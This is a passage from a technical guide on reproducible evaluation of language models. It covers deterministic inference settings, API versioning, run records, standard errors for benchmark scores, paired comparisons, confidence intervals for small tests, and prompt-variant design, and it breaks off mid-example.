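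vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists the models on which the developers have tested the mode, including DeepSeek-R1 and both sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss. vLLM's *Reproducibility* adds an important limit: even with the right settings, results repeat only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. A deterministic mode therefore helps with repeatability, but a second laboratory with different GPUs may still get different text.

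Testers should check batch-invariant mode on their own machines. Yang, In and Zhang (2025, *Batch-invariance*) tried the first version of vLLM's mode and found that outputs still depended on the batch for every small model they tested. They did not test the model that the developers had used, and vLLM has changed since then. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a built-in test that should find only one unique output. For any program, a tester can send a prompt alone, then with 7 other prompts, then with 31, and compare the outputs token by token.

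### What commercial interfaces leave open

A tester who downloads a model can keep a copy of the weights, stay on one software version, choose the number format and save every token. If the tester uses a commercial interface instead, the provider makes most of these choices and may not disclose them.

OpenAI's reference for the Chat Completions interface marks the seed setting as deprecated and says that identical results were never guaranteed. Responses can include a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says that outputs are mostly identical if the seed, the other settings and the fingerprint all match. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even then. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, points out that the company's newer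 Responses interface has no seed setting.

Testers can no longer set the temperature on many reasoning models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and token probabilities from their requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Astra doesn't support. Anthropic returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 changes the temperature, top-p or top-k from its default. A tester can't choose greedy decoding with such models, and can't look for near-ties without token probabilities. The tester can still repeat requests to see how much the answers vary under the provider's settings.

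The trace may also be missing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Haiku 5.5 omits the text of its thinking by default, but developers can request a summary.

The same model name can also refer to different models over time. OpenAI regularly replaces the model behind the name "chat-latest", and its *Changelog* lists one such update on November 24, 2026. Two runs under that name, one on November 23 and one on November 25, could have tested different models. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that each model ID always refers to the same weights, including newer IDs without a date, such as claude-opus-5. Some older models also have short aliases that point to the latest dated version. But a fixed ID doesn't fix all the test conditions, because Anthropic may still change the surrounding system, including the safety classifiers and the sampling logic.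 It acknowledges that such updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

Providers eventually withdraw fixed model versions. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on November 30, 2026, 14 months after the date in its ID, and OpenAI scheduled GPT-4 for shutdown on October 23, 2026. After a provider withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer run it through that interface, and the saved outputs may be the only evidence left. While the model is still available, a tester can detect some changes by repeating a small fixed set of questions every few weeks. Alternating between two commercial models in the same period is a safer way to compare them than testing one in March and the other in October.

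### A run record

A run record lists the test conditions in enough detail for someone else to repeat the run, or at least to see why a repeat gave a different result. The example below is for the multiplication test described earlier, run on a downloaded copy of Qwen3-8B. A real record would contain the exact version numbers.

| Item | Example entry | Error if it is missing | How the error shows |
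|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Qwen3-8B; revision number of the downloaded files | Someone tests a different model under the same name | Scores change after a certain date, with all other settings the same |
| Full prompt and template | The exact text that reached the model, including the system prompt, examples and template markers | The second tester uses other instructions, or leaves the template out | Replies ignore the requested format, continue the question or don't stop |
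| Sampling settings | Thinking on; temperature 0.6; top-p 0.95; top-k 20; seeds 1 to 20 | The program uses its own defaults, or the same seed for every run | Answers vary much more or less than before; with a repeated seed, supposedly separate runs match word for word |
| Token limit | 32,768 tokens for the trace and answer together | A lower limit cuts off long traces | Many outputs have exactly the same length and contain no answer |
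| Precision | BF16 for weights and calculations | Near-ties turn out differently | Greedy outputs match at first, then split |
| Hardware | One NVIDIA A100; at most 32 requests per batch | The order of addition changes | Greedy outputs split on the new machine but still match on the old one |
| Software | Versions of vLLM, PyTorch and the GPU driver; deterministic mode on | An update changes the calculations or a default setting | Outputs change after the update and change back with the old version |
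| Answer extraction | Take the whole number in the last box and remove commas | The program misses correct answers or reads the wrong number | Many answers are blank, or the extracted number differs from the one in the reply |
| Grader | Exact comparison of whole numbers; version of the grading program | Correct answers get a 0, or wrong ones a 1 | Repeated runs agree with each other, but a person who checks the grades does not |

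The tester should also save every raw output. If there is a mistake in the last two rows, the tester can then correct it and grade the saved outputs again without rerunning the model.

The record should contain the full prompt, because a template can add text to the question. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the full prompt for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began with a statement that the model was Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. The prompt for the DeepSeek models lacked this introduction and ended with a marker that opened the trace. Du and colleagues left out the chat template when they calculated their main accuracy scores, and they note that the models might have scored higher with one.

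A token limit can make a model look worse at reasoning than it is. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 problems correctly, gets 5 wrong and runs out of tokens on the other 15. Its pass@1 is 80%, but it was right on 94% of the problems it finished. A tester would follow up on these two figures with different tests, so the record should include how many outputs reached the limit.

Extraction errors can be just as misleading. The answer to 347 × 286 is 99,242. If the program stops reading at the first character that isn't a digit, it extracts 99 from "99,242" and gives the model a grade of 0, while another model that writes "99242" gets a 1. The test would then partly measure whether models put commas in numbers.

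*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle individual characters, for example when counting the letters in a word. It recorded each model's settings and reported how often its program could not read an answer. GPT-OSS-20B had the best average score even though 3.6% of its answers were unreadable and counted as wrong. Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B had none. Another model wrapped its answers in symbols for bold type, so the program needed a special rule to read them.

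The models did not run under the same conditions. Gemma4-31B ran in vLLM with BF16, while GPT-OSS-20B ran in Ollama with a 4-bit format, because no other setup was stable at the time. Part of the difference between their scores could come from the software or the format. Readers can see that possibility from the record, but only another run under matching conditions could test it. Larni and colleagues also explain that their "non-thinking" setting for DeepSeek-R1-32B didn't stop the model from reasoning and only changed how they accounted for the trace. Without that note, readers could easily mistake the two settings for a comparison of the model with and without reasoning.

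For a commercial model, the tester should record the exact model ID, the reasoning effort, the dates and times of the requests, and any fingerprint returned. The precision and hardware are usually unknown, and the tester should record them as unknown rather than leave the fields blank.

### What identical output is good for

Exact repetition makes faults easier to find. If a run crashes on one question, the tester can replay that question and watch what happens. After a software update, the tester can replay an old run and look for the first token that differs. If the settings and seed are the same and the deterministic mode works, the update probably caused the difference.

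Exact repetition is much weaker evidence about what a model can do, because replaying a seed only repeats a single draw. Suppose a model's solve rate on 347 × 286 is 30%, and seed 42 happens to lead to the right answer. A deterministic program could replay that seed 1,000 times and get 1,000 correct answers, but the solve rate would still be 30%. Replaying another seed might produce 1,000 wrong answers.

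Greedy decoding has a similar limit, since it follows one path and doesn't show how close the model came to taking another. In the Feynman test, the ordinary software happened to reveal that "Queens" and "New York City" were almost tied. They presumably still were with the batch-invariant software, but all 1,000 texts were the same, so the near-tie didn't show.

The tester needs different draws to estimate a solve rate, so the example record lists 20 seeds, one for each run. The runs can then differ, and the tester can still replay any of them exactly.

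## Repeating the same test and calculating the uncertainty

The 20 seeds in the example record produce 20 runs, each with a score, and the average score estimates pass@1. Other seeds would have given a slightly different average, and other questions might have given a very different one. The standard error measures how far such an average typically lies from the value it estimates. Most current work on standard errors for language-model tests builds on *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which adapted formulas long used in other sciences.

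### The variance of an average score

Let p be the model's solve rate on a question. A single grade is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p). The variance is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and 0 when the model always or never solves the question. Averaging K independent grades on the same question divides the variance by K.

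Chance also enters through the choice of questions. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population. Another sample might contain more easy ones, so the solve rates have a variance of their own, Var(p). The two variances add up, and averaging over n independently chosen questions divides the sum by n:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{n} + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{nK}$$

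Here E[p(1 − p)] is the average of p(1 − p) over the questions. The part with Var(p) is the question term, and the rest is the answer term. The standard error is the square root of their sum.

Suppose a test has 30 questions, and the model's solve rate is 0.9 on ten of them, 0.5 on another ten and 0.1 on the last ten. The average solve rate is 0.5, and

$$\text{Var}(p) = \frac{0.4^2 + 0^2 + 0.4^2}{3} = 0.107, \qquad E[p(1-p)] = \frac{0.09 + 0.25 + 0.09}{3} = 0.143$$

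| Runs | Question term | Answer term | Standard error, in points | Standard error without the question term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00356 | 0.00478 | 9.1 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 0.00356 | 0.00048 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.00356 | 0.00005 | 6.0 | 0.7 |

Ten runs reduce the standard error from 9.1 points to 6.4, but even unlimited runs can't bring it below 6.0, because they don't add questions. Miller warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as independent observations. Doing so with the 300 answers from ten runs would give a standard error of √(0.25/300), or 2.9 points, which is less than half the correct 6.4.

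The tester should drop the question term if the claim concerns only these 30 questions. This applies when a second laboratory tries to reproduce a score on the same test, or when a tester repeats a fixed set of questions to check whether a provider has changed its model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the examples of a driving test with published questions and a list of important open problems. The question term has to stay if the claim is that the model solves about half of all problems of this kind. Wang criticizes the developers of Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, for leaving the term out of their confidence intervals.

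Competition organizers choose their questions, partly so that they differ in difficulty, rather than drawing them at random from a population. The question term is therefore only a rough guide to what would happen with another set of questions. But leaving it out would mean assuming that another set would be exactly as hard.

The overall score can stay stable across runs while the answers to individual questions change. In the example, the grade would change between two runs on an average of 8.6 of the 30 questions.

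### How much scores vary in practice

In the 20-seed experiment mentioned earlier, Hochlehnert and colleagues tested six models with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, all at temperature 0.8. They used AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023, a set of 40 questions from another American competition. The standard deviations of 5 to 15 points are hard to reconcile with the formula. Since p(1 − p) is never above 0.25, independent draws can't produce a true standard deviation above √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, on a test of 30 questions, or above 7.9 points on a test of 40.

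The 15 points may be the gap between the best and worst runs, since a caption in the paper loosely describes "up to 15%" as variance. Among 20 runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best and worst typically differ by about 15. The paper's later table covers more models, with ten runs each, and most of its standard deviations on AIME 2024 are between 3 and 7 points, with none above 8.9. Either way, a 15-point gap between two runs of one model is larger than many of the improvements that developers report.

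Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged scores over one to ten runs on AIME 2024. The average was very unstable with two runs and much steadier with ten, and they recommend at least ten runs on small tests. The developers whose results they examined had used from 1 to 64 runs and temperatures from 0 to 0.7. Such differences matter for comparisons because changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved a model's average accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved it by up to 8. Higher temperatures tended to give better peak accuracy but less stable scores.

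The formula can also help show whether chance explains the difference of up to 8 points between computing clusters. If each cluster's mean came from ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, its standard error would be 6/√10, or 1.9 points. The highest and lowest of five such means would then differ by about 4.4 points on average through chance alone. A gap of 8 would be unusual, so the hardware or software probably contributed. But 8 points is the largest gap among several models and tests, and picking the largest tends to overstate the effect.

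In another comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran two models in two evaluation programs, with three seeds each. One model scored 26.6% in both, while the other, S1.1-7B, scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. If S1.1-7B's scores varied as much here as in their ten-run test, where the standard deviation was 3.2 points, the standard error of this 4.5-point difference is about 2.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

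### Which training gains stand out

Several teams further trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and reported better scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the original and nine of these variants under standard conditions, running each ten times on AIME 2024. The original scored 28.7 ± 4.8, the variant DeepScaleR scored 37.0 ± 6.6, and the variant Open-RS1 scored 28.9 ± 6.0.

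The ± gives the standard deviation of single runs. It's tempting to see that 37.0 ± 6.6 and 28.7 ± 4.8 overlap and conclude that DeepScaleR's gain could be chance, but the uncertainty of a ten-run average is smaller by a factor of √10. The standard error of the difference between two such averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{6.6^2}{10} + \frac{4.8^2}{10}} = 2.6 \text{ points}$$

DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points is 3.2 times its standard error. Allowing for the small number of runs, the 95% confidence interval for the gain extends from 2.8 to 13.8 points. (If the test were repeated many times, 95% of intervals calculated this way should contain the true value.) For Open-RS1, the gain is 0.2 points, the standard error is 2.4, and the interval extends from about −5 to 5. A small improvement is therefore possible, but the interval excludes the 10 to 15 points that its developers reported across several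 tests.

The same calculation gives these results for four of the nine variants:

| Variant | Gain on AIME 2024 | Standard error | Gain divided by standard error | The same for AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 8.0 / 2.1 = 3.7 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 4.7 / 2.0 = 2.3 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 / 2.6 = 0.7 |
| Open-RS1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.1 | −1.0 / 2.1 = −0.5 |

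With ten runs per model, testers usually call a gain statistically significant if it exceeds about 2.1 standard errors. STILL-3's gain on AIME 2024 meets that threshold, although Hochlehnert and colleagues count it among the models that didn't improve significantly. But comparing nine variants makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. A common correction raises the threshold to about 3.2 standard errors. FastCuRL's gain exceeds this, DeepScaleR's just reaches it, and STILL-3's falls short. DeepScaleR also improved on the 30 different questions in AIME 2025, which strengthens the case that its gain is real.

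Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that FastCuRL's gain did not carry over well to AIME 2025, which they take as a sign of overfitting to older tests. These two results are weak evidence for that, because the gain fell by 2.9 points and the standard error of the fall is also 2.9 points.

Some effects were large enough to be clear with far fewer runs. OpenThinker was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the written traces of a stronger model, and its score on AIME 2024 was 30.5%, compared with 12.3% for the original model. That gain is more than eight standard errors.

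The standard deviations in such tables are themselves rough. With ten runs, a standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter, so the difference between 4.8 and 6.6 means little. Wang recommends estimating the variation from the grades on each question instead. If the model answers a share s of its K attempts at a question correctly, the estimated variance of one grade is

$$\frac{K}{K-1}\, s(1-s)$$

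so 3 correct answers out of 10 give 0.233. Adding up these variances for all n questions and dividing by n² gives the variance of a single run's score. Wang simulated 100 questions with a solve rate of 0.5 and five runs. Calculating the variance from the five total scores made the estimate's own variance about 500 times as large as calculating it from the grades. In other words, the estimate was typically off by about 70% with the first method and 3% with the grades. The better method requires independent draws for each question, so a fault that lowered every grade in one run would go unnoticed. Comparing the two estimates is a useful check for such faults.

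### Repeating tests of whole reasoning systems

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) extended repeated testing to strategies, the procedures people follow when using a model, such as requesting one answer, taking a majority vote among several traces, or searching through a tree of partial solutions. The 2026 revision covers ten strategies with GPT-4.1 Nano and, separately, 12 models with a simple prompt. The six tasks include the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24, programming, science problems and sonnets, with 50 to 109 questions each. The standard design was 30 runs of every combination.

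On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents, Potamitis and colleagues paired runs of two strategies, ReAct and Fleet of Agents. The better strategy won only 77% of the pairs, so running each strategy once would often rank them wrongly. When they compared the models o4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the better model won 88%. If scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a 77% win rate means that the gap between the strategies' average scores is 0.74 times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs. Averaging ten runs of each strategy divides that standard deviation by √10, so the gap becomes 2.3 standard deviations and the better strategy would come out ahead about 99% of the time. These estimates apply only to this pair of strategies on HotpotQA.

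Potatmitis and colleagues define two measures of noise using z-scores, which they calculate by subtracting the average score of all systems on a task from a system's score and dividing by the standard deviation on that task. Run Noise is the variance of a system's z-scores within each task, averaged over the tasks. Global Noise is the variance of all its z-scores across all tasks. For example, if a system has z-scores of 1.1 and 0.9 in two runs of one task, and −0.9 and −1.1 in two runs of another, its Run Noise is only 0.02 because the runs of each task agree closely. Its Global Noise is 1.35 because it is much better at one task than the other.

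These definitions are useful, but the main published values don't seem to follow them. The variance within tasks is part of the total variance, so under these definitions, with 30 runs of each of six tasks, Run Noise could exceed Global Noise by at most about 3%. For majority voting, the main table gives a Run Noise of 8.11 and a Global Noise of 1.16. An appendix gives Run Noise values below 0.07. The main table probably uses another formula or scale. Until this is clarified, a tester should recalculate both measures from the raw scores.

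### The unexplained quarter

Potatmitis and colleagues also divided the variance of individual grades among possible sources. They attributed variance first to the task and the system, then to the difficulty of each question and how particular systems did on particular questions, then to repeat effects (differences between whole runs), and finally to the number of tokens used. Repeat effects accounted for 1.2% of the variance in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models. The variance left unexplained by all these sources was 24.8% for strategies and 26.7% for models.

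A repeat effect appears only if a run does better or worse across many questions. If the model corrects its answer to one question but gets another wrong that it previously got right, the change counts towards the unexplained part. Answers may therefore change often between runs even though the share for repeat effects is small.

According to the formula, some variation remains unexplained even if a tester knows every solve rate exactly. A question with a solve rate of 0.5 gives grades of 0 and 1 in an unpredictable order, however much the tester knows about the question or the system. In the 30-question example, the total variance of a grade is 0.25 and the unpredictable part is 0.143, or 57%. An unexplained quarter would therefore be expected from ordinary sampling on questions that models solve some of the time. It may also include the effects of changes on the provider's servers or other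 unrecorded influences, but its size alone can't show that it does.

If half of all answers are graded correct, the variance of the grades is 0.25. If a quarter of that variance, about 0.063, comes from differences between runs, the score on a 100-question test has a standard deviation between runs of √(0.063/100), or 2.5 points. This share of the variance therefore does not mean that a quarter of the score is noise.

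### Why lower temperatures did not help

To find out what causes the variation, Potatmitis and colleagues tried three strategies on three tasks at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Two of the nine strategy-task combinations always scored 0% or 100%, so they couldn't show any effect of temperature. In the other seven, the scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and sometimes more. Hochlehnert and colleagues, however, had found steadier scores at lower temperatures.

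The two studies ran their models under different conditions. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran downloaded models on their own hardware, with one trace per question. There, random token sampling causes most of the variation, and greedy decoding removes that randomness. Potamitis and colleagues used OpenAI's commercial interface without fixed seeds, where the token scores can change with the server's load. Their strategies also call the model many times per question, so a slightly different early reply can send a search in another direction. One strategy, Fleet of Agents, also makes random choices when deciding which partial solutions to continue.

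Potatmitis and colleagues conclude that variation persists "even under fully deterministic token selection", but temperature 0 doesn't guarantee deterministic selection on a commercial interface. Their result shows that lowering the temperature doesn't stabilize the systems they tested in normal use, but not that sampling is unimportant when a model answers directly. Running the same strategies on a downloaded model in deterministic mode, with fixed seeds for the strategy's own choices, would separate the possible explanations for the variation.

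Miller gives another reason not to lower the temperature to gain precision. Doing so can move variance from the answer term to the question term. In Miller's example, solve rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so every solve rate becomes 0 or 1 and the variance rises to 1/4. All runs now agree, but the lowest achievable standard error for a general claim is √3 times as large. Wang observed a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 changed the main source of noise from the answers to the questions, while the total noise stayed about the same.

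The other experiments by Potatmitis and colleagues had mixed results:

- Clearer prompts and better extraction of answers raised the average score of every strategy. For the simplest, which asks for an answer directly, it rose from 10.6% to 31.3%. The paper describes the variation as unchanged, although that strategy's confidence interval widened from 2 points to 6. Some widening is natural, since scores near zero have little room to vary.
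- Search strategies use an evaluator to judge partial solutions. Replacing the model's own judgement with a program that always judged correctly raised the scores on Game of 24 and made them steadier for all three strategies tested.
- More reasoning effort increased the number of tokens, but did not reliably improve the scores of three models over ten runs per setting. A small improvement could have gone unnoticed, because with ten runs the typical confidence interval for a model was 3.2 points wide.

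The evaluator experiment is the most informative about causes because it changed one component and kept the search procedure the same. However, it covers only a puzzle where perfect evaluation is possible.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, part of the question term cancels out. If a test happens to contain many hard problems, both scores fall and the difference between them may hardly change. Miller therefore recommends subtracting the two models' results question by question and calculating the standard error of those differences. With solve rates p for model A and q for model B, and K runs of each, the variance of the difference is

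$$\frac{\text{Var}(p-q) + \frac{1}{K}E[p(1-p)] + \frac{1}{K}E[q(1-q)]}{n}$$

Without pairing, Var(p − q) becomes Var(p) + Var(q), which is larger whenever the models tend to find the same questions hard.

Suppose model A is the one from the 30-question example, with solve rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and model B has 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 on the same three groups. Model B is better by 10 points on average. The variance of the solve rates is 0.107 for A and 0.087 for B, but the variance of their differences (0, 0.2 and 0.1) is only 0.007. The standard errors of the 10-point difference are:

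| | One run each | Ten runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 12.8 points | 8.6 points |
| Paired | 10.1 points | 3.5 points |

The difference is clear only with both pairing and ten runs. Pairing removes most of the question term, and more runs reduce the remaining uncertainty.

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models to check how common this pattern is. In paired comparisons, the answers usually contributed more noise than the questions. On MATH500, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half of that from the answers. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison with one run could detect between typical models was about 11 points. Pairing or averaging alone reduced this to 8 points, and using both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

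Wang found that with one run per model, the standard error of a paired difference is often close to the standard error of one model's score. Readers who have only the published averages can use this as a rule of thumb. For a score of 50% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.25/500), or 2.2 percentage points, so a difference of less than about 4.4 points would not be significant. The rule comes from tests that grade answers as right or wrong, and it fails when models are mostly guessing at multiple-choice questions.

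The published averages for DeepScaleR don't allow a paired analysis, and the standard error of 2.6 points covers only the answer term. If the gain varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the question term would be 20/√30, or 3.7 points, and the combined standard error would be 4.5. The gain of 8.3 points would then be 1.9 standard errors, not quite enough for a general claim. The similar gain on AIME 2025 is therefore important evidence.

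A statistically significant difference can still be unimportant. With enough runs, a tester could show that a model with a 61% chance of solving each question is better than one with a 60% chance. Wang points out that if users took a majority vote among many answers, both models would approach 100% and the difference would disappear. The tester has to decide separately how large a difference must be to matter.

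### Small tests and perfect scores

The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent values roughly follow a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and checked how often these intervals contained the true value. The 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The bootstrap, which calculates an interval by resampling the observed results, was also unreliable on small tests.

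The failures are easiest to see near the ends of the scale. If a model answers 27 of 30 questions correctly in one run, the usual interval is 79.3% to 100.7%. If it answers all 30, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as if further questions couldn't possibly go wrong. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, where s is the observed share of correct answers and z is 1.96:

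$$\frac{s + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The 95% Wilson interval is 74.4% to 96.5% for 27 correct answers out of 30, and 88.6% to 100% for 30 out of 30. The paper also recommends a Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming that all solve rates are equally likely and updates that assumption with the results. For 30 correct answers out of 30, the Bayesian interval is 88.8% to 99.9%.

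Miller recommended the central limit theorem for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands. They don't give a minimum because it depends on the case. The choice of method matters little in practice for a score near the middle of the scale on 100 questions, but it can change the conclusion for a score of 97% on 30 questions.

Neither the Wilson formula nor the simple Bayesian one accounts for repeated answers to the same question, so a tester can't pool ten runs and enter 270 correct answers out of 300. Bowyer and colleagues provide a Bayesian method for groups of related questions, in which each group has its own solve rate. It can also handle repeated runs if the tester treats the answers to each question as a group.

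### Questions from the same source

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent, but many tests contain several questions about one text or several versions of one problem. In GSM-Symbolic, a program inserts new names and numbers into templates of school mathematics problems. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared two ways of choosing 100 of these problems to test a small mathematics model. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 10 problems from each of 10 templates.

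The standard correction multiplies the variance by the design effect,

$$1 + (V-1)\rho$$

where V is the number of questions per source and ρ is the correlation between results on questions from the same source. With the ρ of 0.74 that Qiu estimated, a test of 30 questions from ten templates would have a design effect of 1 + 2 × 0.74, or 2.48. It would be about as informative as 12 unrelated questions.

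Qiu estimated ρ from other data because a test with few sources doesn't give a reliable estimate. Ordinary 95% intervals for the ten-template tests contained the true score only 54% of the time. Widening them with a ρ from a separate pilot raised this to at least 93%. The correlation was much weaker in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks from 12 software projects, where ρ was 0.037. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects measured the score only about as precisely as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole set. Widening the intervals did not work well for pass@16, the probability that at least one of 16 attempts is correct.

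### Choosing the numbers of questions and runs

If new questions are freely available, a tester who wants to know a model's average score should ask more questions instead of repeating old ones. With the solve rates from the example, the standard error for 300 answers is 6.4 points with 30 questions run ten times each, 3.9 points with 100 questions run three times each, and 2.9 points with 300 questions run once each. Repeated runs are worthwhile if good questions are scarce, the claim concerns particular questions, or the tester wants to know how reliably the model solves each one. The tester needs at least two runs to separate the question term from the answer term.

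For a comparison of two models, Miller gives a formula for the number of questions. Let D be the difference the tester wants to detect, and let V be the top line of the formula for paired differences, which includes the number of runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of D at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{D^2}$$

For the 10-point difference between models A and B, this gives:

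| Runs of each model | Questions needed | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 238 | 238 |
| 3 | 83 | 249 |
| 10 | 29 | 290 |

The total number of answers rises only slowly because mostly the same questions are hard for both models, which makes repeated runs almost as good as new questions. Repeated runs would be a poorer substitute for models that differ more from question to question. The 29 questions in the last row are also close to the sizes at which normal approximations become unreliable, so a cautious tester would use more.

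If the questions are fixed and the claim is only about them, the tester needs to choose only the number of runs. If each system's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of S, the same chance of detecting a difference of D between two systems requires about 15.7 × S²/D² runs of each system. On AIME, with a standard deviation of 5 points, that means 16 runs to detect a difference of 5 points and about 98 to detect one of 2 points. With the ten runs that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend, a tester could detect a difference of about 6.3 points, which is enough for a gain like DeepScaleR's but not for the 1 or 2 points that often separate models ranked next to each other.

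Potatmitis and colleagues justified their 30 runs differently. They calculated that a 5-point difference becomes hard to detect reliably when the standard deviation exceeds 2.1 points, and that nine runs are enough to show that a standard deviation of 4 points is above that level. They then collected about three times that many runs. Their calculation shows that the variation is a problem, but not how many runs would overcome it. By the standard formula, if the standard deviation is 4 points, about 14 runs of each system would give a 90% chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

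These calculations need variances that the tester doesn't know in advance. The tester can estimate them from a pilot with a few runs or from published grades for similar models on the same questions. Wang warns that with few runs, random answers make the solve rates look more spread out than they are. To correct for this, the tester calculates s(1 − s) for each question, averages the results, divides by K − 1 and subtracts this amount from the variance of the observed shares. For a paired comparison, the tester calculates the amount separately for each model and subtracts both. In a test with five runs on MATH500, leaving out the correction gave errors of about 70% in the question part of a paired comparison.

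The multiplication test described earlier can generate as many problems as the tester wants, so one run of many new problems is the better design. With 1,000 problems at each length and a true solve rate of 95%, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000), or 0.7 points. A model that just meets the standard has seven chances to fail by bad luck, one at each length. To keep the overall risk of a false refutation at about 5%, the tester can reject the claim only if the score at some length is about 93.3% or lower, which is at least 2.45 standard errors below 95%. The tester should fix this limit and the number of problems before the run, because someone who keeps adding problems until the score crosses the limit will reject too many models.

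## Changing the prompt without changing the problem

In the multiplication test, all 1,000 problems of a given length would come with the same instruction, such as "Multiply these numbers and show each step of your working". A user might write "Work this out step by step" instead. Adding more problems and more runs would make the score for the tester's instruction more precise, but it wouldn't show how the model scores with the user's instruction.

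A prompt variant is a changed version of a prompt that should still pose the same problem, or one of equal difficulty. When a model does worse on variants, it may be relying on details that shouldn't matter. But the variants may also be harder, have different answers, or lead to replies that the grading program can't read.

### Five kinds of change

| Change | Example | What should stay the same | How to check |
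|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | "Question:" becomes "QUESTION –" | Every word and number of the problem | A program strips out the labels and spacing and compares the rest |
| Paraphrase | "Find the product" becomes "Multiply the numbers" | The meaning, the quantities and the requested form of the answer | Two judges compare each rewrite with the original before the test |
| Order of information | The question comes before the facts | All the facts, the sequence of events and what each pronoun refers to | Someone restores the original order, and someone else solves the new version |
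| Names and numbers | Mira buys 4 boxes; Omar buys 5 | The operations and the size of the numbers | A program recalculates the answer and compares the numbers |
| Irrelevant additions | A sentence about someone else's pencils | The answer and every step towards it | Someone solves the problem with and without the addition |

Layout changes are the easiest to verify, because a program can make them by rule. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) uses a small grammar to change capitalization, spacing, option numbering and the separator after a label such as "Answer". If the options change from A and B to I and II, the program also updates any instruction that mentions them.

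Someone has to judge whether a paraphrased prompt keeps its original meaning. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write about 5,000 versions of the instructions for 25 tasks, then checked each one by hand. About one in eight was wrong. Including the faulty ones hardly changed the models' ranking, presumably because a bad instruction hurts every model, but it could still lower all their scores.

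*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models whether they would first attend to a dog or an unframed painting in the rain. It used a stricter procedure for selecting rewrites, dropping rather than repairing any that either of two judges rejected on any criterion. The tested models' answers played no part in the selection. The paper then compared each of the 262 remaining paraphrases with its original. The four models showed no reliable shift, which the paper takes as evidence of robustness to these rewrites only.

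When a test reorders the sentences of a problem, checking that the original text can be restored is useful, but it does not show that the problem is unchanged. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, reversed the order of the sentences in competition problems and confirmed that a program could undo the change. A reader of the reversed text might still meet "he" before learning who he is. The researchers therefore told the models how they had changed the text, so the models had to restore the order as well as solve the problem.

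Irrelevant additions to a prompt usually change a problem's difficulty, even when they leave the answer unchanged. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) used a language model to write distracting documents. The instructions, which the paper includes, were to keep the correct answer exactly the same but also to write text that "makes the problem harder". A lower score then shows that the model being tested performs worse when distracted, and the tester should describe it that way.

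### One problem and four variants

Suppose the original problem is: "Mira buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils. She gives 3 pencils to each of her 5 friends. How many pencils does Mira have left?" She buys 48, gives away 15 and has 33 left.

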